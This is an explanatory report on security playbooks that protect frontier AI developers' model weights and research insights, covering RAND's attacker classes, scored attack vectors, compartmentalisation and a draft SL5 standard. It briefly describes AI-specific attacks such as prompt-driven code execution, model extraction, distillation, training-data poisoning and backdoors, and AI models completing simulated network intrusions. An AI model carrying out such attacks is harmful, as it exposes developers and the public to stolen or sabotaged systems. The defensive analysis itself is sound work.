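# Security playbooks for defending frontier AI developers against the most capable attackers

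## What a security playbook is and what it defends

A security playbook for frontier AI is an ordered set of threats, priorities and protective measures that a developer can follow and that outsiders can use to judge the developer. A frontier AI developer is a company that trains models at or near the limit of current capability, such as OpenAI, Anthropic or Google DeepMind. The best-known playbook is *Securing AI Model Weights* (2024), by RAND, an American non-profit research organisation. It deals with one danger, the theft of a model, and what a company would have to build to prevent it. RAND, several government bodies and an industry group called the SL5 Task Force have since extended the work.

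### Model weights, and why a copy is enough

A large AI model in storage is mostly a very long list of numbers. During training, the developer feeds the model enormous amounts of data, and a procedure repeatedly adjusts the numbers until the outputs improve. Sella Nevo and Dan Lahav, who co-wrote the RAND report, told SecurityWeek that "model weights" is a casual term for all of these trainable parameters. The weights hold what the model has learned, and in a frontier model they take up terabytes.

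Weights cost far more to produce than to use. RAND cited reported training costs of $78 million for OpenAI's GPT-4 and nearly $200 million for Google's Gemini Ultra, and a developer also needs data and a good deal of unpublished know-how. A thief who has the weights needs only computing power and the model's architecture. RAND put the cost of computing power at less than half a cent per thousand tokens (fragments of words). The architecture is the arrangement of the network into which the weights fit, and a thief might be able to infer it from their structure. A model of this size will not run on a laptop, but it will run on a rented rack of suitable chips. *Securing AI Algorithmic Insights* (Brass-Gershovich, Steratore and colleagues, 2026) contrasts weights, which are usable at once, with stolen research methods, which are useful only to a group with the chips, data and engineers to act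 on them.

The copy also lacks most of the model's safeguards. The filters, monitoring and account rules that the developer places around the running model don't come with the weights. The model's training to refuse dangerous requests does, but the new holder can train those refusals away. The evidence comes from open-weight models, whose weights anyone can download. Microsoft and NVIDIA warn in a joint paper that further training, merging or compression can weaken such a model's built-in protections while leaving its performance on tasks intact, according to Help Net Security's *With open-weight AI, more of the security burden falls on enterprises* (2026). The NTIA, the US government's telecommunications policy agency, adds that misuse of these models is harder to monitor than misuse of models that people can reach only through a provider's interface.

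The owner of a leaked model cannot take the copy back. By 2024, RAND counted one case, and arguably two, in which one of the most capable models of its time had leaked irreversibly: a Meta language model in 2023 and a model from the French company Mistral in early 2024. For the same reason, the playbook cannot help protect a model whose developer has chosen to publish it, since anyone may have a copy.

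Misuse through the public interface differs from theft because the user never possesses the model. When someone asks a chatbot for help with a cyberattack, the request goes to the developer's machines, where the developer can log it, refuse it or close the account. If someone finds a way around a safeguard, the developer can fix it for all users. In April 2026 an unauthorised group reportedly reached Anthropic's Mythos Preview model through a contractor's access, an incident that *Closing the AI Security Gap* ranks among the company's most significant recent lapses. Even so, a developer can revoke that kind of access, which it cannot do once someone has a copy of the model.

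Distillation falls between theft and misuse. RAND's *Countering Model Distillation* (2026) defines it as training a new model on the outputs of a more capable one. The distiller may send only ordinary-looking queries and never touch the original weights, yet ends up with an imitation that the original developer does not control. RAND's 2024 report covers distillation because its scope is the "theft, copying, or mimicry" of weights. It leaves out ordinary misuse of the interface, tampering with a model and attacks that only put a model out of service.

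### What a playbook contains

A playbook names the asset to protect, describes the attackers who might want it, lists measures against them, puts the measures in order and sets out how to test them. In RAND's version, each part depends on the one before. The report lists 38 attack vectors, or distinct ways of getting closer to the model weights, from guessing a password to seizing the building by military force. It then estimates which attackers could carry out each one. Each level of protection corresponds to a class of attackers, and a measure against a vector belongs to the lowest level whose attackers have a real chance of using that vector. For example, eight of the 38 are probably out of reach for amateurs and criminals but within reach of leading states, so a company preparing only for criminals can defend against those eight later.

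RAND advises a company to make one level's measures mature and effective before it spends heavily on the next, because costs rise steeply. However, a company that must move up several levels within a few years should start early on whatever takes longest to build. Tests become harsher at higher levels. Outside reviews begin at the second level, and a well-funded external red team (a group hired to attack the system as a real adversary would) is added at the third. At the fourth, the company also tries to steal its own weights.

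A security playbook differs from a binding standard, a compliance regime and an incident-response playbook. A binding standard states requirements precisely enough for an assessor to mark each one met or unmet, and a law or contract obliges the company to meet them. A compliance regime adds inspections and penalties for failure. RAND described its benchmarks as "neither a complete standard nor a compliance regime" and asked security teams to use them as information for their own decisions. An incident-response playbook covers how to prepare for, detect, contain and report incidents, which is only part of the defence. One example is the set of ten voluntary practices that three US agencies issued in October 2026, which National Law Review's *When the AI Agent Goes Off-Script* summarises.

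### How RAND built the 2024 report

RAND issued an interim report in 2023 and the final one in May 2024. In the press release (RAND, 2024), Nevo, then director of the RAND centre responsible, called the study a "first-of-its-kind playbook" for AI companies facing the most sophisticated attacks. RAND repeated in the release that the benchmarks were guidelines, not requirements.

RAND's main source was interviews with 32 experts (the report's conclusion gives the number as 31). Six worked on information security in government national security posts and six were prominent in the security industry. Eight were senior security staff at frontier AI companies, and another six held other senior posts there. Four were independent AI experts who had earlier worked at such companies, and two specialised in insider threats. Current employees of the developers made up almost half the panel. They knew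 how the systems run in practice, but their employers would bear the cost of whatever the report recommended.

Besides conducting interviews, the researchers read academic papers, commercial security reports, government guidance and press accounts, largely to check the experts' claims against real attacks. They listed an attack vector if there was evidence that someone had used it successfully, if most of the experts who commented on it thought it was new but likely to be used, or if several experts described cases that had never become public. Experts then estimated how feasible each vector was for each class of attacker, revised the estimates in rounds and debated them at in-person workshops.

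The levels are therefore structured expert judgement. No one has measured how often a system built to a given level withstands the attackers it is meant to withstand. RAND reported that the experts largely agreed on the two lowest levels, differed over details of the third, and disagreed fundamentally about the top two. Some thought the third level's measures were sufficient against every attacker, while others thought no system could seriously hinder a top-priority operation by a leading state.

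### Five classes of attacker, five levels of protection

RAND sorts attacks by "operational capacity" (OC), which combines the people, time, money, infrastructure and prior access behind a single operation. Each security level (SL) is defined by the attacker class with the same number. The table gives the definitions in plain words.

| | Attacker class (OC) | Upper limit of what the operation can draw on | What a system at the matching level (SL) can do |
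|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Amateurs | One person with some limited security expertise, several days, $1,000; no existing tools or access | SL1: probably stop amateur attempts |
| 2 | Professionals looking for an easy target | One broadly capable person, several weeks, $10,000; own attack tools, no access | SL2: probably stop most opportunistic professional attacks |
| 3 | Criminal syndicates and insiders | Ten experienced professionals, several months, $1 million, major attack infrastructure; or an insider with far fewer resources but significant access | SL3: probably stop criminal syndicates and insiders |
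| 4 | Leading state-backed groups on routine operations | 100 people skilled in hacking, spying and physical operations, a year, $10 million; the legal cover and interception powers of a state | SL4: probably stop most routine operations of this kind |
| 5 | The most capable states on their top priorities | 1,000 people with expertise years ahead of public knowledge, several years, $1 billion; access built up over decades | SL5: plausibly stop most of these operations |

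The attacker's budget grows a million-fold from the first row to the last. The largest change in kind comes between the third row and the fourth, where the attacker gains the powers of a state. Under RAND's definition, the top cyber-capable nations can run more than 100 fourth-row operations a year. Fifth-row operations are the handful that the most capable states care about most.

RAND acknowledged that ranking attackers on a single scale simplifies a good deal, because their money, skill and access can vary independently. The third class, for example, includes both a disgruntled researcher with a valid login and a group of ten professional criminals without one. RAND put them together because robust defence against either costs about the same, so SL3 includes the measures against both. RAND was also less confident about SL5. It said that each of the first four levels would "likely" thwart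 its attackers, but only that someone could plausibly claim the same of SL5, and in 2024 it judged SL5 impossible to reach at the time.

### Fixed levels or self-defined needs

General security frameworks have been moving away from fixed levels. The Cybersecurity Framework of the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), for example, lets each organisation define its own requirements. RAND granted that this makes it easier to fit security to an organisation's circumstances, but objected that two competent, honest teams with different views of the threat can reach very different conclusions about what would stop the same attacker. A company protecting mainly its own profits bears most of the loss if it guesses wrong, but if a frontier developer guesses too low and a hostile state copies a dangerous model, the loss falls on people who had no part in the decision.

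A second reason was that developers had promised stricter precautions for more dangerous capabilities. Anthropic did so in its Responsible Scaling Policy and OpenAI in its Preparedness Framework, both from late 2023. According to RAND, such policies did not yet include concrete plans for the security measures. With numbered levels, a company can specify in its policy which level it must meet, and a policymaker can ask whether the company has reached it. There was also precedent in frameworks for one narrow kind of system, such as the US federal standard for cryptographic modules. These are often more prescriptive because the systems they cover are similar enough to share requirements.

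RAND saw that a company can follow every instruction in a framework that is too flexible and remain insecure, while under one that is too prescriptive, the team works through the list and stops looking at its own network. To limit the second danger, RAND separated the goal from the list. Each level is defined by an outcome, which is that the system stops a certain class of attacker. The benchmark attached to it is the experts' estimate of the minimum measures, which a company may adapt. A developer could complete the whole SL3 benchmark and still fail to stop that class of attacker because a forgotten copy of the weights sits on a poorly guarded server, and extra spending on software security would not make up for it. A company's claim to be "at SL3" is therefore ambiguous unless it specifies whether the company has achieved the outcome or only completed the benchmark.

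The levels also don't specify how much protection a particular model needs. The developer or its regulator decides that. RAND still uses the flexible approach in some of its work. *AI Security Guide and Risk Assessment Tool* (Hodgson, Schwindt and colleagues, 2026), for example, offers steps aimed at the risks that matter most for a given system.

The fixed scale has become the common reference for frontier developers. The task force described in the Institute for Security and Technology's *The Security Level 5 Taskforce* takes its name and goal from the top level. Daily Sabah's *OpenAI, Anthropic models vulnerable to state-backed hackers* relays a Financial Times report that OpenAI and Anthropic stood at or just below level 3 on the scale.

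### The documents that followed

The 2024 benchmarks mostly name measures without specifying them closely enough to audit, and they cover only weights. Three later documents address these gaps. RAND's *Achieving AI Model Weight Security Level 3 (SL3)* (2026) turns the third level into 262 controls, single requirements that a company can implement and check, adapted from NIST's general catalogue of security controls, SP 800-53. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues apply the five attacker classes to algorithmic insights, the methods and know-how that make models better, and define five matching "insight security levels". *SL5 Standard for AI Security* (Thiergart, Tzfati and colleagues, 2026) is a first draft of requirements for the highest level, starting with the buildings, hardware and organisational capabilities that take years to prepare. It is written as an overlay on the NIST catalogue, meaning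 a document that adapts existing controls to a particular use.

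## Deciding which assets to protect first

A frontier developer cannot give all its assets the strongest protection, so its security team has to list and rank them. A typical list includes model weights, algorithmic insights, the source code for training and running models, training data, and cryptographic keys, which unlock encrypted files or certify that software is genuine. It also includes data centres, which an attacker can disable but not copy.

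Each asset has three properties to protect. Confidentiality means only authorised people can read it, integrity means nobody has altered it without permission, and availability means it works when someone needs it. Theft is a loss of confidentiality, and sabotage is a loss of integrity or availability. A public web page in the training data, for example, is not confidential, but an attacker who plants text on it may be able to corrupt the model.

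The list also has to cover copies. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues point to notebooks on researchers' personal devices, email attachments, chat logs, abandoned code repositories and drafts of conference talks. Some weights were also still on researchers' laptops as late as May 2025, according to *Security*, a talk by Thiergart (2025), co-leader of the SL5 Task Force.

### RAND's case for putting weights first

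RAND (2024) gave two reasons for protecting the weights first: they hold in one place the results of the expensive work of making a model, and a developer has a realistic chance of guarding them.

One reason to protect a model first is that a single file contains the result of work a rival would otherwise have to reproduce. For GPT-4, RAND cited an estimate of thousands of GPU-years (one GPU-year is one graphics chip working for a year) and a rumoured ten terabytes or more of training data, in addition to the research that made the training work.

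The argument is sound for a thief who wants to use the model, but weaker for one who wants to build the next model. The Chinese company DeepSeek reported spending $5.6 million on computing for the final training run of its V3 model, excluding earlier research and experiments. Analysts put its total spending on hardware at well over $500 million. A thief who has only the weights would miss much of what the researchers learned from those experiments, including which ideas failed.

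The file also loses value quickly. Between 2012 and 2023, better algorithms halved the computing power needed to reach a given level of performance about every eight months, according to Brass-Gershovich and colleagues. If that trend continued and nothing else changed, a model that cost $200 million to train would cost $100 million to match after eight months and $50 million after sixteen.

RAND's other argument, about feasibility, is partly that model weights are so large that copying them should be easier to notice or prevent than copying a small file. The published weights of the Chinese model Kimi K3 occupy about 1.56 terabytes, according to Tom's Hardware's *China's open-weight AI models are now just 4 months behind*. That fits on one ordinary hard drive, and a connection of one gigabit per second could transfer it out of a building in about three and a half hours. At one megabit per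 second, the transfer would take 144 days. The size of the weights makes them harder to steal only if the developer limits how fast data can leave and controls who can attach a drive.

RAND also argued that most uses of a model don't require free access to the full file. An engineer usually needs the model's answers or a measurement of its behaviour, and can get either through an interface that does not allow copying. However, Thiergart and colleagues list activities whose systems do need direct access to the weights: training, inference (running the model), fine-tuning and mechanistic interpretability (studying a model's internal workings). These make up much of a developer's daily work, but the developer can still confine them to a known set of machines.

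The developer cannot do that with the other assets on the list. A model's architecture is small enough for an engineer to remember, and many more people need to know it. Much of the training data comes from public sources or commercial suppliers, so the developer never had exclusive control of it.

### Why algorithmic insights are harder to guard

The July 2026 RAND study by Brass-Gershovich and colleagues examines algorithmic insights. Some concern how a model is designed and trained, and one example is the transformer, the network design behind today's language models. Others improve a model after its main training, or make a finished model cheaper and faster to run. The study's definition excludes weights, raw datasets and anything already public.

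A thief who is able to use a stolen insight can gain more from it than from a stolen model. One example in the study is reinforcement learning from human feedback, a method that uses people's ratings of answers to make a model more useful. A rival that had obtained the method before publication would not have gained a working model, but could have improved every model it trained afterwards.

How hard an insight is to protect depends on how complex it is, how many people need it, where it is recorded, and whether outsiders can infer it from the finished system's behaviour. Its value to a thief depends partly on how well it transfers to other models and how long it stays ahead of what others know. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues found no strong correlation between an insight's value and how easy it is to defend. Workshop participants said the central idea of the transformer could have leaked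 through an overheard phone call or a chat at a party.

An insight can be easier to steal than model weights because it contains so little information. A page of notes takes up a few kilobytes, and Kimi K3's weights are hundreds of millions of times larger. A camera pointed at a whiteboard can't steal weights directly, but it may capture an entire insight. In 2014, researchers at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology recovered intelligible speech from high-speed video of everyday objects vibrating in a room. In 1945, the Soviet Union gave the US embassy in Moscow a wooden seal with a listening device hidden inside, which the Americans didn't find until 1952.

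Brass-Gershovich and colleagues list 44 attack vectors in nine categories. Nine vectors involve unauthorised physical access, nine involve non-trivial access to data or networks (including surveillance), and seven involve human intelligence (getting information from or through people). The other 19 cover attacks specific to AI systems (five), supply chains (four), running unauthorised code (three), stolen credentials (three), undermining access controls (two) and bypassing them (two).

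Of the 44, 38 carry over from the weights report. The six additions are surveillance from outside a building, surveillance from inside it, reading over someone's shoulder, drawing secrets out of an employee in conversation, knowledge that former employees take with them, and poisoned training data that causes a model to leak insights later. The developer's own AI tools can also leak secrets. For example, a coding assistant with access to the whole codebase may suggest a secret technique to an engineer who isn't allowed to open the file it came from.

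The experts rated several attack vectors as feasible even for amateurs, including exposed passwords, faulty configurations and former employees. They considered human intelligence gathering the most serious threat overall.

Because of the ways insights spread, a developer has to reduce the number of places where an insight exists and the number of people who know all of it. The main measure is therefore compartmentalisation, which means dividing knowledge into separately guarded parts. The study illustrates its five insight security levels (ISL1 to ISL5) with a researcher on a fictional company's data team who asks about another team's training recipe.

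| Level | Main additions | What the researcher receives |
|---|---|---|
| ISL1 | Threat detection on key devices and networks; private AI instances for internal tests | The full recipe, since any logged-in employee can open it |
| ISL2 | Sharing only with teams that need to know; disk encryption; exit procedures for departing staff | A summary, after her manager asks the other team's leader |
| ISL3 | Formal compartments with codewords and their own confidentiality agreements; no personal devices or removable storage; clean desks; limits on screen capture | A summary without the techniques, through a logged channel that raises an alert at a first transfer |
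| ISL4 | Separate encryption keys for each compartment; soundproof and radio-shielded rooms; privacy filters on screens; no externally hosted coding assistants; travel rules | A summary that two people have approved, with a marker that ties any leaked copy to her |
| ISL5 | Separate hardened facilities; staff confined to one top compartment; no remote work; possibly housing on site | A summary on hand-carried storage, from people whose names she does not know |

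These levels supplement the protection of weights. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues expect a developer to meet a suitable weight security level first, partly because stolen weights can reveal some of the methods behind them. The two levels need not match, so a developer that thinks attackers mainly want its weights might protect them at level 4 and its insights at ISL2.

Unlike weight security, the top levels restrict where researchers work, whom they talk to and where they travel. The experts generally agreed on the drawbacks and security benefits of such measures, but not on whether the benefits were worth it. Former intelligence staff mostly thought physical measures such as soundproofing were essential against states, while some cybersecurity specialists doubted that they were necessary or cost-effective. Thiergart argued in her talk that the extreme compartmentalisation of US government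 programmes would reduce AI companies' productivity too much. The study can't settle that question, since its 20 workshop participants included only one specialist in AI research. ISL2 is easier to justify because it adds little burden and already prevents one stolen password from exposing every team's work.

### Covered models and the wider asset list

The draft SL5 standard by Thiergart and colleagues has a broader scope than either RAND report. It covers "covered models", research and software that could help an adversary develop comparable capabilities, inputs, and outputs. Inputs matter because an attacker can use them to poison a model or plant a backdoor, a hidden behaviour that a chosen signal sets off, while a rival can use outputs for distillation. The standard aims to protect integrity and availability as well as confidentiality.

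A covered model is a frontier model that passes a capability threshold the developer has designated as requiring SL5. The draft sets no threshold. Its main use case is a company approaching fully automated AI research, where the model is worth more for internal research than for customer revenue. Such a company might set the threshold at the ability to complete a research project without human help, decide which test result demonstrates that ability, and test each new model. For models that nobody has assessed yet, RAND's 2024 report suggested applying the protective measures by default to any that might be risky.

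The task force wants developers to be able to activate SL5 within six months of deciding to do so. A company that decides only after detecting the dangerous capability in a finished model could therefore leave that model under weaker protection for half a year. To avoid this gap, it needs either a forecast of the capability or a lower threshold that triggers the preparations.

Letting the developer set the threshold also brings back the problem that RAND's fixed levels were meant to solve. A developer can still underestimate the security it needs, now at the earlier step of deciding whether its model is covered.

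### A worked ranking, for theft and for sabotage

Suppose a developer scores each of five assets from 1 (low) to 3 (high) on how much harm a successful attack would do, how easy the asset is to attack and how easy it is to defend. It multiplies each asset's three scores and protects the asset with the highest product first.

| Asset | Theft: harm × ease of attack × ease of defence | Sabotage: harm × ease of attack × ease of defence |
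|---|---|---|
| Model weights | 3 × 2 × 3 = 18 | 3 × 1 × 3 = 9 |
| Cryptographic keys | 2 × 3 × 3 = 18 | 3 × 3 × 3 = 27 |
| Training recipe (an insight) | 3 × 3 × 1 = 9 | 1 × 2 × 1 = 2 |
| Source code | 2 × 2 × 2 = 8 | 3 × 3 × 2 = 18 |
| Training data | 1 × 3 × 1 = 3 | 3 × 3 × 1 = 9 |

Weights and keys tie for first place among the assets to protect from theft. A key is useless without the encrypted file, but a thief who has both can decrypt the weights, so the team should protect them together. The recipe would do as much harm as the weights in a capable rival's hands and is easier to steal. It ranks lower only because it is so hard to defend. Without the defence score, the recipe would come first with 9, ahead of weights and keys with 6 each. The case for putting weights first therefore depends heavily on RAND's feasibility argument.

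If the developer fears sabotage instead, keys move clearly into first place, because someone who holds a signing key can make altered software look genuine. Source code rises from fourth to second because an outsider can tamper with it without entering the developer's network, by slipping a change into an open-source package it depends on. Training data rises from last place to share third with the weights. Weights are harder to alter unnoticed than to copy, since the team can compare them with a stored fingerprint. The recipe drops to last, though Thiergart warned that stolen algorithmic secrets can make later sabotage better informed.

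Data centres have no row in the table because they cannot be copied, but they should have one if the developer is also worried about sabotage. With a harm score of 3 and scores of 2 for the other factors, they would come third with 12. The type of attack also affects how facilities are built. In the SL5 draft, a developer chooses which parts of the US intelligence community's building standard to apply based on whether it is mainly worried about stolen weights and keys or also about sabotage and stolen insights.

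Multiplying rough scores has a flaw: it gives low priority to assets that are hard to defend. Training data gets the maximum scores for harm and ease of attack under sabotage, yet its overall score is only 9. Such assets need research into better defences, or a plan for coping with a successful attack. Thiergart and colleagues require developers to fund research on detecting malicious training data because the best available methods are insufficient against sophisticated attackers.

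### If rivals are only months behind

Guarding weights at great expense may not be worthwhile when anyone can soon download a model that is as good. The research group Epoch AI found in May 2026 that the best open-weight models had trailed the best closed ones by four months on average since January. The software non-profit Mozilla put the gap at about 4.4 months in September, Tom's Hardware reported. On 3 December, *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (Raschka, 2026) put Kimi K3.1 Pro 93 days behind the closed frontier and Amazon's Ergo 177 days behind. If the methods also leak through conversation, strong security might seem to provide only a few months of secrecy.

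A lead of a few months can still be valuable, however, and the gap is somewhat wider in cyberattack skills. The Decoder's *Open-weight models now match frontier cyber performance from just four months ago* reports that the UK's AI Security Institute found open models four to seven months behind in mid-2026, down from six to ten for most of 2025. In October, Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* put the gap at six to seven months. Software makers can use that time to find and fix flaws before every attacker has an equally capable tool, though the institute warned that the shrinking gap leaves defenders less time to prepare. A thief who takes the weights on release day has the model for that whole period. One who takes them earlier also gains the months before release, which comparisons of published models do not count.

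The same number of months also means a larger capability gap when progress is fast. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues cite a threefold yearly gain from better algorithms and fivefold yearly growth in training compute. Together these multiply effective compute by 15 a year, or about 2.5 over four months.

Thiergart replies in her talk that she expects the incentive to sabotage a competitor to rise steeply when two countries are nearly tied and AI systems do much of the research, because even a short interruption might then decide who leads. She says that nobody knows how long a recovery would take. If she is right, developers in a close race have reason to give integrity and availability higher priority rather than relax security.

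Guarding weights also remains useful when insights leak, because a rival with only the insights still has to pay for a training run. Running stolen weights takes substantial equipment (Mozilla's configuration for Kimi K3 lists 64 or more AI chips), but the states and large companies most capable of stealing weights can afford it. The gap between closed and open models may also depend partly on security, because rivals catch up faster if they can copy a model through its outputs or learn the methods from former employees.

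The objection does hold for older models. Once an open model matches a closed model's dangerous capabilities, spending more to keep the closed model secret protects little beyond its commercial value, and the developer can take it off the covered list. Open models lag closed ones by about four months, so a yearly review of that list would be too slow. Secure buildings and vetted staff take years to prepare, far longer than any one model stays ahead, so a developer has to justify them by all the models they will protect.

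## Estimating what attackers can do

Once a security team has ranked its assets, it has to estimate which attacks each kind of attacker could carry out. RAND sorted 38 attack vectors against model weights into nine categories and scored how feasible each vector was for each attacker class, from amateurs (OC1) to the top-priority operations of the most capable states (OC5). The scores date from 2024, and AI models have since become much better at hacking.

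### The 38 attack vectors

The table lists the vectors in plain words and gives one case for each category. Most of the cases appear in RAND's appendix, though RAND puts some in a different category because a single breach usually involves several vectors.

| Category | Attack vectors | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Running unauthorised code | Flaws with an available fix; known flaws without a full fix; single zero-days (flaws the maker does not know of); zero-days at scale | The WannaCry ransomware infected 200,000 computers in 150 countries |
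| Compromising credentials | Social engineering (tricking staff); password guessing; exposed credentials; turning a foothold into wider access | In 2022 an attacker entered Uber's systems by deceiving staff with targeted messages |
| Undermining access control | Flaws in encryption or authentication; planted backdoors; flaws in the access control software; secrets that a protocol depends on | The CIA and German intelligence secretly owned the cipher-machine maker Crypto AG and weakened its products |
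| Bypassing the main security system | Wrong settings; poorly guarded copies; weaker ways to log in | In 2023 Microsoft accidentally exposed 38 terabytes of data, including keys and passwords |
| AI-specific attacks | Flaws in machine-learning software; tampering with its supply chain; prompts that make a system run code; model extraction; distillation | The LeftoverLocals flaw, disclosed in 2024, let one program read another's data in a graphics chip's memory |
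| Non-trivial access to data or networks | Reaching air-gapped networks; side channels, such as stray radio signals; eavesdropping | The Stuxnet malware reached isolated machines in Iran's nuclear programme, using at least four zero-days |
| Unauthorised physical access | Access to sensitive machines; planted portable devices; devices kept elsewhere; evading entry controls; defeating secure hardware; armed break-in; military takeover | A thief took a US government employee's laptop holding data on 17.5 million veterans and serving personnel |
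| Supply chain | Services and equipment; outside code; vendors with access to information | Attackers reached the retailer Target through its heating and ventilation contractor |
| Human intelligence | Bribes and cooperation; extortion; placing a candidate in a job; leverage over the organisation; access that the organisation approves | In 2020 a Russian man offered a Tesla employee $1 million to install malware, and the employee reported him |

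The attackers who breached LastPass, a password-manager company, combined several of these vectors. They exploited a flaw in media software on an employee's personal computer, more than two years after a fix had come out. They then recorded the employee's keystrokes and used the captured password to reach sensitive company material. The attack would have worked even if the company's own servers had been fully up to date.

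Many attack tools are cheap. RAND cites a $180 USB cable that gives an attacker remote control of a device, and a $400-a-month phishing service that defeats some multifactor authentication (a second check at log-in). RAND was also particularly concerned about emergency accounts, which let a few people, sometimes in legal or compliance departments, bypass the normal controls. A single one of these people may have access to every relevant encryption key.

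### How RAND scored them

Each score is an estimate of the chance that a single operation using a given vector succeeds against a single target. A score of 1 means a chance of up to 20 per cent, 2 means 20 to 40, 3 means 40 to 60, 4 means 60 to 80, and 5 means more than 80 per cent.

An attack counts as a success if it directly brings the attacker closer to stealing the weights, even if other steps remain. Taking over a company laptop counts only if it helps the attacker advance towards the weights, so a laptop with no useful permissions does not count. The estimate combines the chances that the weakness exists, that the attacker can exploit it, and that the attacker is willing to, given the cost and risk. Military takeover gets a low score partly because few states would accept the consequences.

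RAND assumed that the victim was an average technology company with only the widely available defences of SL1, the lowest security level. For vectors that consist of defeating a particular defence, such as secure hardware, RAND assumed that the victim also had that defence. A frontier developer with better security can expect attackers to have lower odds of success with many vectors, so it has to adjust the scores to its own network.

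The scores also don't give the odds of a complete theft. If an attack needs three independent steps and each has a 50 per cent chance of success, the whole attack works one time in eight. An attacker with several ways of completing each step has better odds.

Most of the experts commented on fewer than half of the vectors, and RAND encouraged them to focus on estimates they thought were wrong. Some gave ranges or comments instead of numbers. Each published score is therefore RAND's judgement of where opinion centred, not a calculated average. RAND disregarded claims that the evidence contradicted, such as a claim that a class of attackers could not use a vector that several of its members had already used. A score that nobody challenged may have had wide support, or few experts may have looked at it.

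| Attack vector | OC1 | OC2 | OC3 | OC4 | OC5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Social engineering | 3 | 4 | 5 | 5 | 5 |
| Turning a foothold into wider access | 2 | 3 | 5 | 5 | 5 |
| Single zero-days | 1 | 2 | 4 | 5 | 5 |
| Zero-days at scale | 1 | 1 | 2 | 4 | 5 |
| Bribes and cooperation | 1 | 1 | 4 | 4 | 5 |
| Reaching air-gapped networks | 1 | 1 | 2 | 2 | 4 |
| Side channels | 1 | 1 | 1 | 2 | 3 |
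| Military takeover | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 2 |

RAND treats a vector as feasible for a class if its score for that class is above 1. By this rule, 10 of the 38 vectors are feasible for OC1, 15 for OC2, 29 for OC3, 37 for OC4 and all 38 for OC5. The biggest increase is from OC2 to OC3, which includes both professional criminals and insiders. RAND scored whichever member of a class was best at each attack, so OC3 gets a high score for any attack that either group does well.

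Eight vectors are feasible for OC4 and OC5 but not for the first three classes: planted backdoors in access control systems, model extraction (reconstructing a model's weights by querying it), side channels, evading entry controls, defeating secure hardware, armed break-ins, placing a candidate in a job, and leverage over the organisation. Military takeover is feasible only for OC5. A vector scored "infeasible" can still have a chance of success of up to 20 per cent per operation.

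### Why repeated attempts matter

RAND's scores are for one operation, but a valuable target faces many. If each operation has a probability *p* of success and the operations are independent, the probability that at least one of *n* succeeds is 1 − (1 − *p*)ⁿ. If attackers attempt 20 operations, each with a 10 per cent chance of success, the probability that all of them fail is 0.9²⁰, or about 12 per cent. The attackers therefore have about an 88 per cent chance of succeeding at least once, even though the vector has the lowest possible score. To keep the attackers' overall chance below 10 per cent across those 20 operations, the defender would have to reduce the chance per operation to about half a per cent.

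Real operations are not fully independent, however. Twenty attempts to exploit the same flaw all fail if the company has installed the update that fixes it. Suppose half of companies are immune and each operation against the others has a 20 per cent chance of success, which averages to the same 10 per cent. After 20 operations against each company, attackers will have broken into nearly every vulnerable company but no immune one, or about 49 per cent of all companies. Removing a weakness completely stops every attempt that relies on it, and a company that investigates failed attacks can do this before the next attempt.

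### Where the experts disagreed

The experts' estimates varied little for digital attacks: running code, stealing credentials, and undermining or bypassing access control. They varied much more for surveillance, physical access, supply chains and human intelligence, which fewer researchers study and fewer attackers use. The experts were especially divided about side channels. Most agreed that the feasibility of AI-specific attacks was very uncertain, and that insiders are a significant source of risk across many of the categories.

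Zero-days at scale were the main exception to the agreement on digital attacks. The dispute matters because, according to RAND, defending against an attacker with two zero-days is very different from defending against one with 50. An attacker with two may get past the outer layer and then run into monitoring software or a second barrier, while one with 50 may be able to get past those too. RAND expected the Chinese government to have access to most zero-days reported from China before a fix exists, because Chinese law requires people to disclose them to the state first.

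For all attack vectors, opinions converged much more about OC1 to OC3 than about OC4 and OC5. The scores are therefore a better guide for a company defending against criminals than for one defending against states, which costs far more.

RAND gave several reasons its scores might be too low. Most advanced hacking groups operate for years before anyone discovers them, and many national security experts said that the vast majority of top state attacks they knew about had never become public. States also develop methods long before others do. By 1974, IBM had discovered differential cryptanalysis, a powerful way of breaking ciphers, and the US National Security Agency already knew of it. The public learned of it only in the late 1980s.

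Estimates based on cost can mislead too. A flaw in a web browser might cost $500,000 to buy or develop, but a state that already has one can use it again for much less. RAND also assumed that the attacker is a foreign state that wants to stay hidden. A developer has a much harder task if its own government is willing to use its powers against it.

Other assumptions make the scores too high for a well-defended developer, because the scores describe the most capable attackers in each class against a company with basic security. The sizes of both biases are unknown, so a team should treat the difference between a 2 and a 3 as small and spend more time working out whether an attack vector applies to its own systems.

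### The operation that SL5 has to stop

The draft SL5 standard is designed to defend against RAND's OC5 attacker, which has about 1,000 experts, several years and up to $1 billion. Over four years, the full budget comes to about $250,000 per person per year, so pay could absorb much of it. The operation can afford this because RAND's figure excludes the tools and access the state already has.

An OC5 operation costs little relative to the largest states' resources. RAND reports that the US Department of Defense allocated at least $3.7 billion to cyber operations in 2020, so $250 million a year would be about 7 per cent of that. The FBI's director implied in 2023 that China had more than 175,000 hackers, so a team of 1,000 would be under 1 per cent of them. North Korea allegedly spends $400 million to $800 million on cyber operations, and one OC5 operation would take about a third to two-thirds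 of that. A frontier model might be one of the few targets that get this priority.

Most attacks on software and credentials already score 4 or 5 for OC4, so OC5 can't score much higher on them even if it is much better. The scores that rise by two points from OC4 to OC5 are for reaching air-gapped networks, evading entry controls, breaking in with weapons, placing candidates in the organisation, gaining leverage over it and using approved access. A developer that can stop routine state operations therefore has to improve its isolation, buildings and staffing to stop top-priority ones, however good its software security is.

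### How AI has changed attackers since 2024

RAND flagged seven attack vectors that could change very rapidly: social engineering, password guessing and the five AI-specific attacks. It did not flag zero-days in general or expanding from a foothold to wider access, and AI has since made rapid progress on both.

The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) tests whether models can break into simulated company networks. In April 2026, it found that Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview was the first model to complete a 32-step attack on a small, weakly defended network, succeeding in three of ten attempts. AISI also estimates the length of cyber tasks that models can complete with 80 per cent reliability, measured by the time a human expert would need. In February 2026, it estimated that this length had doubled every 4.7 months since late 2024, according to Help Net Security's *AI cyber capability is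 speeding past earlier projections*. Three months earlier, AISI had estimated a doubling time of eight months.

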